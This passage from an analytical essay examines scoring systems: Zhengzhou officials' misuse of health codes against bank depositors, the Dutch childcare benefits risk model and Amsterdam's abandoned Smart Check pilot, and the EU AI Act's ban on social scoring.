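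Infection could not explain this. Zhengzhou had no Covid-19 risk areas at the time, and other travellers entered the city without trouble. *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reports that police took two depositors to a school and told them to return to their home towns. Sending them across the country would have made little sense if the police had thought they were infectious.

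Depositors who stayed at home tested the system by scanning pictures of Zhengzhou's venue codes, and their health codes turned red too. A man in Shenzhen learned from his local government that Henan had issued his red code and the national platform had copied it. The code therefore restricted his movements more than a thousand kilometres away. A depositor in Zhengzhou said that the codes of four relatives registered in the same household had also turned red.

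Two newspapers, Yicai and Southern Metropolis Daily, did much to publicize the story. State media then attacked the local authorities, as Pekingnology's *State media leading backlash against local abuse of China's health codes* shows. A commentary from an offshoot of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the red codes a typical case of lazy government. The Zhengzhou depositor's and her relatives' codes turned green again on 14 June, the day of the heaviest coverage. Three days later, the city's discipline commission, which investigates misconduct by officials, opened an inquiry.

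### What the inquiry found

The commission announced its results on 22 June. It found that two officials had made the decision and three other people had carried it out. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* lists their posts and penalties.

| Person | Post | Part in the case | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | Head of the social control department in the city's epidemic command centre | Decided | Dismissed from Party and government posts |
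| Zhang Linlin | Deputy head of the same department | Decided | Serious Party warning and demotion |
| Chen Chong | Official responsible for managing health codes | Carried it out | Serious demerit |
| Zhao Yong | Official responsible for social stability | Carried it out | Demerit |
| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of a city data company | Carried it out | Demerit |

Of the 1,317 people affected, 446 had scanned a venue code in Zhengzhou. The other 871, about two thirds, were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone sent them, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code system* (2022). The commission said that Feng and Zhang had acted without authorization and broken the province's rules on changing codes.

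Feng was also a deputy head of the city Party's political and legal affairs commission, whose work includes "stability maintenance", the official term for preventing unrest. He therefore had both a reason to keep the depositors away and authority over a system that could do it. Officials captured the system by ignoring its criteria for a red code, which were sound.

Someone must have given the officials the names or identity numbers of the banks' customers, but Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that the commission did not explain where this information came from. Chen Zhi, a Shanghai lawyer, told the magazine that the banks should be held responsible for disclosing their customers' details, and described the penalties as internal to the Party. The commission also applied a state law on the discipline of public officials, so his description is slightly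 too narrow, but none of the penalties was criminal.

### Red codes in July and the repayments

Some depositors' codes turned red again on 7 and 8 July. In *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*, the journalist Feng Hao (2022) found about ten cases in other provinces, in which a message on the screen said that Henan rated the person's health risk as high. Around 400 depositors were planning to arrive in Zhengzhou on 8 July, according to one of them.

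Zhengzhou's data bureau blamed a system upgrade the night before and said it had fixed the errors by 8 a.m. Depositors suspected the red codes were a warning, partly because they turned green as soon as depositors called the city's hotline. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that Jia Mei, a homemaker in Shandong province, found her code red at 6 a.m. and called two hours later. Her code turned green within minutes. This fits both explanations, because she called at about the time the bureau said it had finished the repair.

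An upgrade might have restored old data that included the June list of depositors. If so, the July codes were an accident that could happen only because nobody had deleted the list. A record of who or what changed each code would have shown whether this happened, but the bureau did not publish one.

On 10 July, a large crowd of depositors protested outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, and security officers dispersed them by force. The next day, the provincial regulators promised to start repaying customers, as Central Banking's *Chinese authorities step in amid banking crisis in Henan* reports. They began with deposits of up to 50,000 yuan and raised the limit in steps to 500,000 yuan, the maximum that deposit insurance covers, by the end of August. Customers with larger deposits had to wait for the rest.

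The regulators may have planned the payments before the protest, so the timing does not prove that the protest caused them. But the depositors had gone almost three months without an answer from their banks or regulators and had few other ways to apply pressure, and the red codes kept many of them from protesting.

### The rules and the end of the codes

*Innovative public strategies in response to COVID‐19* reports that official notices had already banned using personal information collected for epidemic control for other purposes. Feng and Zhang therefore did not exploit a gap in the rules about what the codes were for. When a reporter asked about red codes at a State Council press conference on 24 June 2022, the health official Lei Zhenglong replied that local governments must never assign or change a code for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. He was repeating existing policy and announced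 no new control to enforce it.

The rules on procedure were much weaker. Shen and Wang found that the national measures of January 2021 set out principles for coding and data protection but did not specify who had which powers and duties in managing the codes. They called for a national law with public rules on changing a code's colour and a right to redress, including through the courts.

China began to abandon its strict epidemic controls in late 2022, and people no longer needed a green code to enter shops, use public transport or travel between cities. A separate national app that recorded people's travel closed on 13 December, and its operators deleted the records. Guangdong province shut several health code services and scheduled their data for destruction, but kept the code itself running. Beijing merged its code into an app for public services and let residents choose whether to carry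 over their identity details.

Shen and Wang would keep the codes in a reformed, voluntary form, partly because local governments have spent so much on them and would have to pay again in another pandemic. The money already spent is a poor reason to keep them. The cost of rebuilding is a better one, but Hangzhou and Shenzhen had working codes within weeks in 2020, so a city that deleted its system could probably replace it in time. Because codes can be rebuilt that quickly, deleting them gives limited protection against a government that wants to control people's movements and already has their phone and identity records.

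### What exposure and punishment achieved

Zhengzhou's officials faced consequences quickly. The first reports date from 11 June, at least some codes were green again by the 14th, and Feng had lost his posts by the 22nd. Journalists could investigate, and state newspapers demanded punishment. The case is evidence that China's system can sometimes correct itself.

The correction had limits. The city's own discipline commission ran the inquiry, and its findings went no further than Feng and Zhang. The commission named none of the police who sent depositors home, though they were also enforcing the plan, whether or not they knew why the codes were red. Several depositors told Sixth Tone they found the report unconvincing. As in Suining, whose points scheme the newspapers had attacked, the targets were local officials. Criticising them also protected the central government, which needed people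 to trust the codes.

The misuse also came to light partly because officials were clumsy. They gave red codes to more than a thousand people who used the same banks and could compare their experiences in group chats. Someone targeted alone would have had much less evidence. When a Chengdu lawyer's code turned red in 2021 as he passed through Xi'an on his way to a trial, he had no such pattern to point to.

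If technical faults wrongly turned, say, one code in 10,000 red, 90,000 of the 900 million users would be affected, so one lawyer's unexplained red code would not prove that officials had changed it. But it would be practically impossible for independent faults to affect all of the dozen depositors whom Sixth Tone first interviewed. The abuses that become public are therefore likely to be the large ones, and the Zhengzhou case is little evidence of how often officials changed a single person's code.

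### Overrides, logs and outside review

A system like this needs some way to change a rating by hand, because its data are sometimes wrong. One man who returned to Xi'an from a neighbouring city found that his travel app had recorded him as coming from the Philippines. An override can spare people in his position an unnecessary quarantine, but whoever controls it can also use it to give someone a false colour.

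In 2021 a Zhengzhou resident had to produce four kinds of document to get a health code changed to green. A city could require at least as much documentation from an official who wants to turn a code red. It could also allow manual changes only to green, so that anyone who wants a red code has to enter its cause, such as a positive test or contact with a named case. Contact tracers could still act fast, but an official who wanted to stop a protester would have to invent a medical record that someone else could check.

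Requiring a second signature would probably not have stopped Feng. Five people from the epidemic command centre, the stability office, the code's managers and a data company took part, so he could easily have found another signer. A second signature would help only if it came from someone who did not take instructions from him.

An access log, which records who changed each entry and when, helps only if somebody checks it. The system evidently kept some record, because the commission could count the affected people exactly and tell where they had scanned codes. Nobody seems to have acted on that record until newspapers published the story.

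A regular outside check could have found the false red codes without newspaper reports. A reviewer would compare all red codes with test results, contact lists and quarantine orders, and ask about any that matched none of them. This would expose a false code given to one lawyer as readily as those given to 1,317 depositors. The check works because a red code, unlike a company award in Zhejiang, should be based on medical records.

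The check also needs a closed list of reasons for a red code. Chongqing's interim measures on health codes (2021) barred other uses of the personal data, but gave red codes to people who needed isolation "for other reasons". An official could cite that clause to give almost anyone a red code, and a reviewer would struggle to show that it did not apply.

Chongqing let people appeal through a hotline or the app, but the staff who handled appeals came from the data, health, police, telecommunications and political and legal departments. In Zhengzhou, the same arrangement could have sent a depositor's complaint to colleagues of Feng and Zhao. An appeal to a court or another body outside the city's control would have avoided that. To be useful, that body would also have needed the power to order the city to restore a green code within hours, because a depositor who won a week later would already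 have missed the protest.

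## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands

The Netherlands has independent courts, free elections and a free press. Its tax authority still used a secret risk score from 2013 to 2020 to choose which parents' childcare benefits to investigate, during a campaign against fraud in which it wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. Amsterdam later tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications, but dropped it in 2023 after a pilot.

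Both scores estimated how likely an application was to contain an error. An investigator can check such an estimate, which nobody could do with Eastmere's weights. Most people also support the stated purpose, since money lost to fraud cannot help families who need it.

### How the childcare model chose families

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. It covers up to 96 per cent for low-income families and a third for those with high incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so even an honest family may have to repay some of the money. About 583,000 households received the benefit when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the tax authority ran it.

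Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the risk model worked. The model's developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect. The model used several dozen risk factors, some worth more points than others, and an application's risk score was the total for the factors it met. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant. The model could also adjust itself as it learned from experience.

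One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. An applicant without it got a higher score than an otherwise identical applicant who had it. Nationality was therefore a risk factor, although the government told Amnesty International that it was not.

*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) quotes a government analysis of the people the model selected. They disproportionately lived in cities, lacked Dutch nationality, had no partner and had a household income below €20,000. They also tended to have several children in childcare for long hours, far from home. Some of these characteristics may well predict mistakes, since a single parent with three children in childcare has more forms to fill in. But a model that predicts mistakes does not necessarily predict fraud, and the tax authority often treated the two alike.

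### From a high score to a debt

A family's payments stopped as soon as it was selected for review, before anyone had found an error. The civil servant who then reviewed the file knew that the score was high but not why. Some of these officials later told the accountancy firm PwC that they might have searched the parents' papers extra carefully for something to confirm the high score. Parents had to produce annual statements, records of hours and proof of payment, sometimes for several years at once. When they asked which document was missing or wrong, the tax authority refused to explain.

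The authority could reclaim the entire childcare benefit if the childcare contract lacked a signature, or if the parents paid their own share late or incompletely. Suppose a poor family's childcare cost €12,500 a year and the state paid 96 per cent, or €12,000. If the parents paid €100 less than their €500 share, they could owe the whole €12,000. A rich family with the same bill would have received about €4,200, so it could lose only about a third as much for the same mistake.

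Officials could also label a parent a fraudster, however small the error. If that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority presumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking. Parents presumed to have acted this way could not repay in instalments. Amnesty International, drawing on a parliamentary report, says the authority used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster.

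Nobody knows exactly how many families this harmed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. By June 2021, 42,000 people had come forward as victims. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes or their jobs.

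Officials also searched their databases by nationality to select people for investigation without the model. In response to a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, at most 2.5 per cent of whom had initially been under suspicion.

### The fraud register and SyRI

A high score could also bring in the tax authority's fraud team, which could enter people in a separate register of suspected fraud called the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (FSV). Someone who had to repay benefits could normally keep a protected minimum income and ask for a payment plan, remission or a debt settlement. The authority treated people in the FSV who had large tax debts differently, and in some cases harshly. Half of those in the register were also on a watch list, so for a long time officials checked every application or change they submitted, which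 gave officials more chances to find a missing signature.

The tax authority also used the scores of more than 9,000 people in preliminary searches for organised fraud. It proposed 561 suspicious addresses to joint inspection teams, 56 of them solely because of the risk score. Until 2019, it also trained other models on the scores. These uses fit Genicot's point that a score becomes social through its use, because a number designed for sorting benefit applications came to influence how officials treated people elsewhere.

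PwC could not establish how often a score had led to an entry in the FSV, because entries could also have other causes. The authority's records were too poor to reconstruct how the scores had affected individuals.

SyRI (System Risk Indication), a different system, combined government records to pick out people who might be committing fraud. In *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, Wieringa calls the lawsuit over it a landmark case. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The legislation did not specify which facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk, or how the model worked. It also did not require the government to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, so they could not defend themselves.

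The judgment did not rule out risk scores with better rules. Later that year the Netherlands' highest court for welfare cases, which had already accepted risk profiling in principle, stressed that an authority must be able to explain why it checked someone. The city of Eindhoven could not say why it had found a resident's address suspicious, so the judges could not test whether the profiling was lawful.

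SyRI at least had published legislation that a court could examine. Parents and journalists could not get meaningful information about the childcare model, and it is hard to challenge a score in court when nobody outside the office knows it exists. The tax authority switched the model off in July 2020 because it breached the core principles of data protection law.

### How the scandal came to light

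The first clues came from people who could compare cases. According to the tax publisher Nextens, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere reported a problem after half of its parents lost their benefits. Almost all of those affected were of foreign origin. The Zhengzhou depositors noticed a pattern in a similar way, because they all used the same banks.

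In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. Four government advisory bodies also warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly put people in serious financial trouble. The scandal reached the wider public in 2018, and Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept reporting on it. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the cabinet resigned the following month.

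Zhengzhou punished its officials within eleven days of the first reports, while the Dutch correction took years, partly because people can see when they have a red code but can't see their risk score. In the Dutch inquiries, however, Parliament examined the national government's own policies, while Zhengzhou's inquiry went no higher than city officials.

### Votes, savings and silence

Politicians had made benefit fraud a prominent issue since the 1980s, and enforcement became harsher from 2011. Çapkurt writes that the tax authority introduced the model quickly because parliament wanted more action against fraud, but that the authority lacked the professional organisation and safeguards to do so carefully. Politicians could expect credit for demanding such action. Many of the people harmed had little political influence, and those without Dutch nationality could not vote in parliamentary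 elections.

The tax authority also had to show that its new methods recovered enough money to cover their cost. Suppose a fraud team costs €1 million a year and finds twenty real frauds worth €20,000 each. It has recovered €400,000 and needs another €600,000. It can look for more fraud or reclaim whole benefits from parents who made small mistakes, and money from either source counts equally toward the target.

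It is harder to prove that officials were protecting themselves. Amnesty International lists obstruction of legal and investigative procedures among the government's failings, and officials had an obvious reason to avoid questions about decisions they could not defend. But a reviewer who did not know why a file had a high score could hardly have explained it to the parents, so some of the silence probably came from the design of the system. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that use of the model had unjustifiably interfered with people's private lives.

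The Dutch shortcuts nearly all favoured recovering money from parents. Officials stopped payments first, reclaimed the full amount and presumed intent above a threshold, and these practices continued despite repeated warnings. There is a good case for calling all this an error, since no party or firm stole the money, the purpose was public, and nobody has shown that the designers wanted to harm foreigners. But a merely careless state should take too little from parents as well as too much.

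I would therefore call this limited capture. The tax authority needed to justify its spending and politicians wanted to look tough, and these pressures pulled the system away from finding false claims. This is a weaker form of capture than Eastmere's mayor scoring attendance at party rallies, because nobody had to intend the result. It is also harder to spot, because every official involved could sincerely say they were fighting fraud.

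### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for checking welfare applications. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city mainly wanted to keep vulnerable people out of debt, because applicants who receive too much have to pay back the excess.

Under the existing process, a caseworker reviewed each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped that a model would flag fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model might spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

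Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background indirectly. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how each item affects the score, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of one group, the model would have learned that suspicion from their results, and leaving out nationality could not prevent this. More than half of the training cases were also labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only around 7 per cent of people.

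The safeguards went well beyond those of the childcare model. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, lists the data and explains that three different employees would handle a flagged application. The first decided whether it needed investigating, the second investigated, and the third made the final decision. The first employee used a six-question checklist meant to prevent blind trust in the score. Applicants could refuse to let the model process their data, but none did, perhaps because they trusted the city or feared that refusing would look suspicious.

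### Four ways to measure bias

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much whether a model is judged fair depends on the measure of fairness used. The table gives the article's figures for the city's original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
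| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures make the model look unfair to non-Dutch applicants. By the fourth it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The measures are connected by a simple equation,

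*W* = *F* × *D*

where *W* is the share of a group that the model flags wrongly, *F* is the share it flags, and *D* is the share of those flags that are wrong. For non-Dutch applicants, 53.0 per cent times 33.3 per cent gives 17.7 per cent. If the city made *W* equal for both groups and *D* stayed lower for non-Dutch applicants, the model would still have to flag more of them. Equal wrongful flagging and equal flagging are then incompatible.

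The figures also imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in these data were labelled as deserving investigation. When rates differ between groups, improving fairness by one measure tends to worsen it by another. The difference may be misleading, because the city admitted that its staff applied the label subjectively.

Amsterdam chose to equalise *W* because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be flagged wrongly as people with a Western nationality.

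The city then reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and more to those whose files had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. This almost closed the gap between the two groups. But it widened the gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city had not tried to correct.

### The participation council's objections

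Amsterdam had also asked for advice from its participation council, a body of up to 15 members that included benefit recipients and their representatives. The city presented the plan in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council called for the project to stop.

The council objected that the variables then under consideration included year of birth, which it thought discriminatory, and that there was too little transparency and democratic control. Its strongest argument was that analysing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, 48 of 1,600 applicants would have committed fraud. If the model flagged 400 people and caught all 48, 88 per cent of those flagged would still have committed no fraud. The city could reply that the model also screened for honest mistakes, which can put people in debt.

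The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead with the pilot. Elected city council members heard about it only in the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, thought the city was informing them instead of asking them to decide.

Better safeguards might not have won over the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI for welfare decisions and did not change their basic rejection of it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the participation council, said the council had distrusted Smart Check from the start.

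### The pilot and the decision to stop

Between April and August 2023, Smart Check assessed 1,582 real applications and flagged 408 of them, about one in four. It was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of its earlier bias. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

Accounts differ on whether the model worked. The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed figures supplied by the city, found that investigations mostly increased and that the chance of finding a real problem barely changed. It adds that Smart Check had fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The claim of better performance is therefore weak. A higher threshold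 might have reduced the number of flags but would not necessarily have removed the bias.

The evidence of bias is also weaker than it looks. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women had applied, a gap of 22 per cent would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Staff also judged which flags were wrong, so their own biases could have affected the result.

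In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable. Groot Wassink later said that continuing with a biased model would have been hard to justify and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Political pressure, which had hurried the childcare model into use a decade earlier, helped to stop this one, partly because voters and journalists now knew the harm such a model could do.

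The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with Deloitte, which had also developed the childcare model.

### Whether caseworkers are fairer

When the city dropped Smart Check, the decision went back to caseworkers. The city had tested them as well, and they too were more likely to be wrong about women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to the old process was also a decision, with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

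This is a good reply to the city's stated reason. If bias disqualifies a model, the city should at least correct bias among its caseworkers, but Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it. A model is also easier to test, because researchers can change one detail of an application and run it again. However, a biased model affects every applicant, not only those seen by one unfair caseworker.

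The reply is much weaker against the participation council, which had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. The council's argument about proportion would also apply to a perfectly unbiased model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, but a mistake might only mean that someone receives an unnecessary letter.

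### Redress and compensation

Parents in the childcare scandal could do little at the time, because they did not know about the score and the authority would not tell them what they had supposedly done wrong. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused, and more to those with larger losses. By June 2021 about 19,000 people had received this money, fewer than half of the 42,000 who had come forward.

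A fixed sum is quicker to pay than one that depends on each family's losses, but it gives families the same amount for very different harms. The payment also did not specifically compensate people for discrimination. The remaining cases moved slowly because the authorities cooperated poorly, the procedure was complicated and politicians kept changing their demands. In October 2021 the minister responsible warned that settling everything could still take "very long". Amnesty International's figures end that autumn, eight years after the model came into use, so they do not show how many families were still waiting in 2026.

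A November 2021 decision by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021) set out the findings behind a €2.75 million fine for the finance minister, as head of the tax authority. According to the technology magazine Computable, the tax authority should have deleted data on Dutch citizens' second nationality by January 2014. The fine equals the minimum compensation for about 92 parents. Since one public body imposed it on another, it probably deterred officials less than the fall of the cabinet did.

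People who suspect that a score has affected them still face obstacles. In March 2024, parliament asked for a list of all the national government's profiling tools. EU data protection law generally bans important decisions about people that are based solely on profiling. The cabinet declined the request because the data protection authority had advised that a tool falls outside this ban if it meets five conditions, including meaningful human review and informing the people concerned. Çapkurt replies that nobody can tell whether the ban applies to a tool without knowing how its scores influence officials in practice.

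Amsterdam has published a fairness handbook, and the national government has collected guidance for public bodies. But TU/e's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) finds that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far statistical measures of bias match the legal test for discrimination. A rejected applicant might therefore prove that a model wrongly flags one group more often than another and still not know whether a court would call that discrimination.

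## The European Union's ban on social scoring

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union has banned some social scoring that uses AI. The ban is in Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, a 2024 law that prohibits the most dangerous uses of AI and regulates other risky ones. It covers private firms as well as governments, but applies only if a score leads to worse treatment in a part of a person's life unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or too harsh for what the person did.

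Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission explained how it interprets each condition in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding, so the courts will ultimately decide what the conditions mean.

### The conditions

The ban applies only if the rating comes from an AI system, which *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and turns inputs into outputs. The system must evaluate or classify individuals or groups, and the result can be a number, a ranking or a label. Sorting people by age or height can count as classification, even though it involves no judgement of them.

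For the ban to apply, the rating must also draw on data from "a certain period of time", which normally excludes a grade for a single occasion. In one of the Commission's examples, a migration authority uses cameras and motion sensors in a refugee camp to work out who might abscond. If the system analyses people's behaviour over time, it meets this condition.

The data must concern people's social behaviour or personal characteristics. The Commission reads both terms broadly, so behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and characteristics include income, health, address and type of car. Genicot finds it hard to imagine an AI-based rating of an individual that would not fit this description. An ordinary credit score fits it, so a score's lawfulness depends almost entirely on how people use it.

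The ban applies only if the score leads to worse treatment. An extra fraud inspection can be enough, even if the person suffers no particular harm. The score must play a sufficiently important part in that treatment, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. An agency therefore can't escape the ban just by having an official sign each decision.

The ban can apply even when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. The Commission bases this on a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA does not lend money, but the court held that its score could count as an automated decision under data protection law, because an insufficient score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan.

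Finally, for the ban to apply, the treatment must fail at least one of two tests. It fails one if it takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The Commission's examples include a tax office that uses people's social habits or internet connections to choose whose returns to inspect, and a labour agency that decides who gets help finding work based partly on their marital status and chronic illnesses. Poland abandoned a similar system for profiling unemployed people after it was found unconstitutional.

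Alternatively, the treatment can be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The Commission imagines an agency that scores families to find children at risk, then removes children from parents who have occasionally missed a doctor's appointment or received traffic fines. Another of its examples fails both tests and closely resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

### A permitted score and a banned one

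Two of the Commission's examples show how the conditions work together. In one, a car insurer uses a device in the car to record speeding and other risky driving, and charges risky drivers more. In the other, a city rates its residents' trustworthiness by whether they volunteer enough, return library books on time, put their rubbish out on the right day and pay local taxes promptly. It withdraws benefits from residents with low ratings and watches them more closely. The table assumes that both use AI.

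| Condition | Insurer's driving score | City's trustworthiness score |
|---|---|---|
| Rates people on behaviour over time | Yes | Yes |
| Leads to worse treatment | Yes, a higher premium | Yes, lost benefits and more surveillance |
| Unrelated context | No, driving data affect car insurance | Yes, library records affect benefits |
| Unjustified or disproportionate | No, if the increase matches the risk | Yes, the penalties are severe and the misconduct minor |
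| Result | Permitted | Banned |

The Commission lists the city's score only under disproportionate treatment, but it seems to fail the test of context too, so a smaller cut in benefits would not necessarily make it lawful. The insurer could lose its protection if it tripled a driver's premium over one slight case of speeding. If it sold its driving scores to landlords, a landlord who rejected tenants because of them could break the ban, even though the insurer designed the scores for a lawful purpose.

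When a regulator investigates, the organisations that supply and use the system have to show that the scoring is legitimate. They must explain how the system works and where its data come from, and justify treating anyone worse. This helps people with low scores, who usually know much less about the system than the organisations do.

### From "trustworthiness" to context

European law against automated judgements of people began in France. In 1970 the French health ministry designed GAMIN, a statistical system that used health certificates and facts such as parents' occupation to identify children at risk. Children it flagged could be forced into special education, and it was more likely to flag children from poor families. Criticism of GAMIN was a major reason France passed a law in 1978 against basing decisions about people solely on automated processing. That rule later became Article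 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

In 2019 a group of experts advising the European Commission distinguished scores for a single field from general assessments of a citizen's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity". The ban on social scoring that the Commission proposed in its 2021 draft of the AI Act covered general assessments, if public authorities, or others acting for them, used AI to rate people's "trustworthiness".

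Many people in Europe associated social scoring with China. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, explained the ban in 2023 by saying that "China uses it to control individuals." China had no national system that scored every citizen, but *Prohibited practices under the draft AI Act*, an article by the law firm Taylor Wessing, described one that monitored all areas of life and could lower people's scores for crossing the street at a red light.

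The EU's data protection authorities proposed extending the ban to private bodies. The member states' governments agreed in November 2022 and the European Parliament in 2023, so the ban can cover a bank or an insurer. The final text also omits the word "trustworthiness", so its definition no longer singles out judgements of character. The draft already contained the tests of context and proportion, but it applied them only to ratings of trustworthiness. Those tests now mostly determine whether a score is banned.

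Lawmakers may have dropped the word because it was vague, or because Europe's own welfare and credit scores had become more pressing than China's. Even so, the Commission's example of the city looks like a Western idea of a Chinese points scheme, and a Chinese city that copied it today would break the central government's rules too.

In November 2021 China and the other member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Germany and Italy had proposed the words on scoring with China in mind. China probably agreed readily because it does not regard its own system as the kind of scoring they meant. The recommendation is not binding and does not define social scoring, so a government can support it without changing what it does.

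### Whether the wording is too vague

The European ban defines its terms in more detail, but most are matters of degree. Almost any score used to share out something scarce treats somebody less favourably. For example, if a ride-hailing app offers its best-rated drivers the most profitable trips, the other drivers get worse ones. Whether that breaks the ban depends on whether the difference is justified, which the Act provides no way to measure.

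It is also difficult to say when two contexts are unrelated. Someone's social network may help predict whether they will repay a loan, so it is statistically related to credit. But that does not settle whether lenders should be allowed to use it. If sexual orientation happened to predict default, most people would still want to keep it out of a credit score.

It is hard to see what principle separates two of the Commission's own examples. A welfare agency may not estimate the risk of fraud from people's performance at work, because the connection is not apparent. But an authority may use data on how well refugees follow camp rules in decisions about their employment, because the Commission considers those data relevant.

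The Act's preamble exempts lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose. This gives little guidance to someone designing a new score who wants to know whether it is lawful. The Commission repeatedly says that this requires a case-by-case assessment.

Governments could instead publish lists of the data a score may use and the penalties it may carry, as China has done since 2021, and have auditors check the data. They could also require a second algorithm alongside the first to help people detect bias, or begin by using scores only as advice. A list is easier to apply than a word like "unrelated". But whoever writes the list decides what goes on it, and China's list permits official honours, which favour people and firms on good terms with the authorities.

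The two approaches can also work together. The Commission accepts that complying with a law that specifies the relevant data, such as the rules on consumer credit, can help keep a score outside the ban. Such laws would then deal with familiar kinds of score, leaving the ban to cover schemes that nobody had thought to regulate.

Lenders have begun to consider the hour at which someone applies for a loan, or whether the applicant's contacts are bad borrowers. Genicot regards the ban's broad wording as an advantage because it lets applicants challenge such practices in court without waiting for a new law. By contrast, the Act's rules for high-risk systems rely largely on the companies that make and use those systems to identify and reduce the risks.

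He also stresses that the ban has no exceptions. Article 22 of the GDPR permits automated decisions if a national law authorises them, if a contract requires them or if the person explicitly consents. None of these would make a banned social score lawful. In principle this makes the ban stronger than the GDPR, but probably by less than it seems, because the words "unjustified" and "disproportionate" allow many of the arguments that exceptions would. A lender, for example, can still argue that its data predict default and that refusing the loan is therefore justified. If a court agrees, the ban does not apply.

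The Commission's guidelines match Genicot's reading on several points, including that the ban can apply when someone other than a score's maker acts on it. This adds less support than independent agreement would, because he sent a draft of his article to the Commission's team in August 2024 and they reproduced some of his statements. Courts have not yet ruled on his reading.

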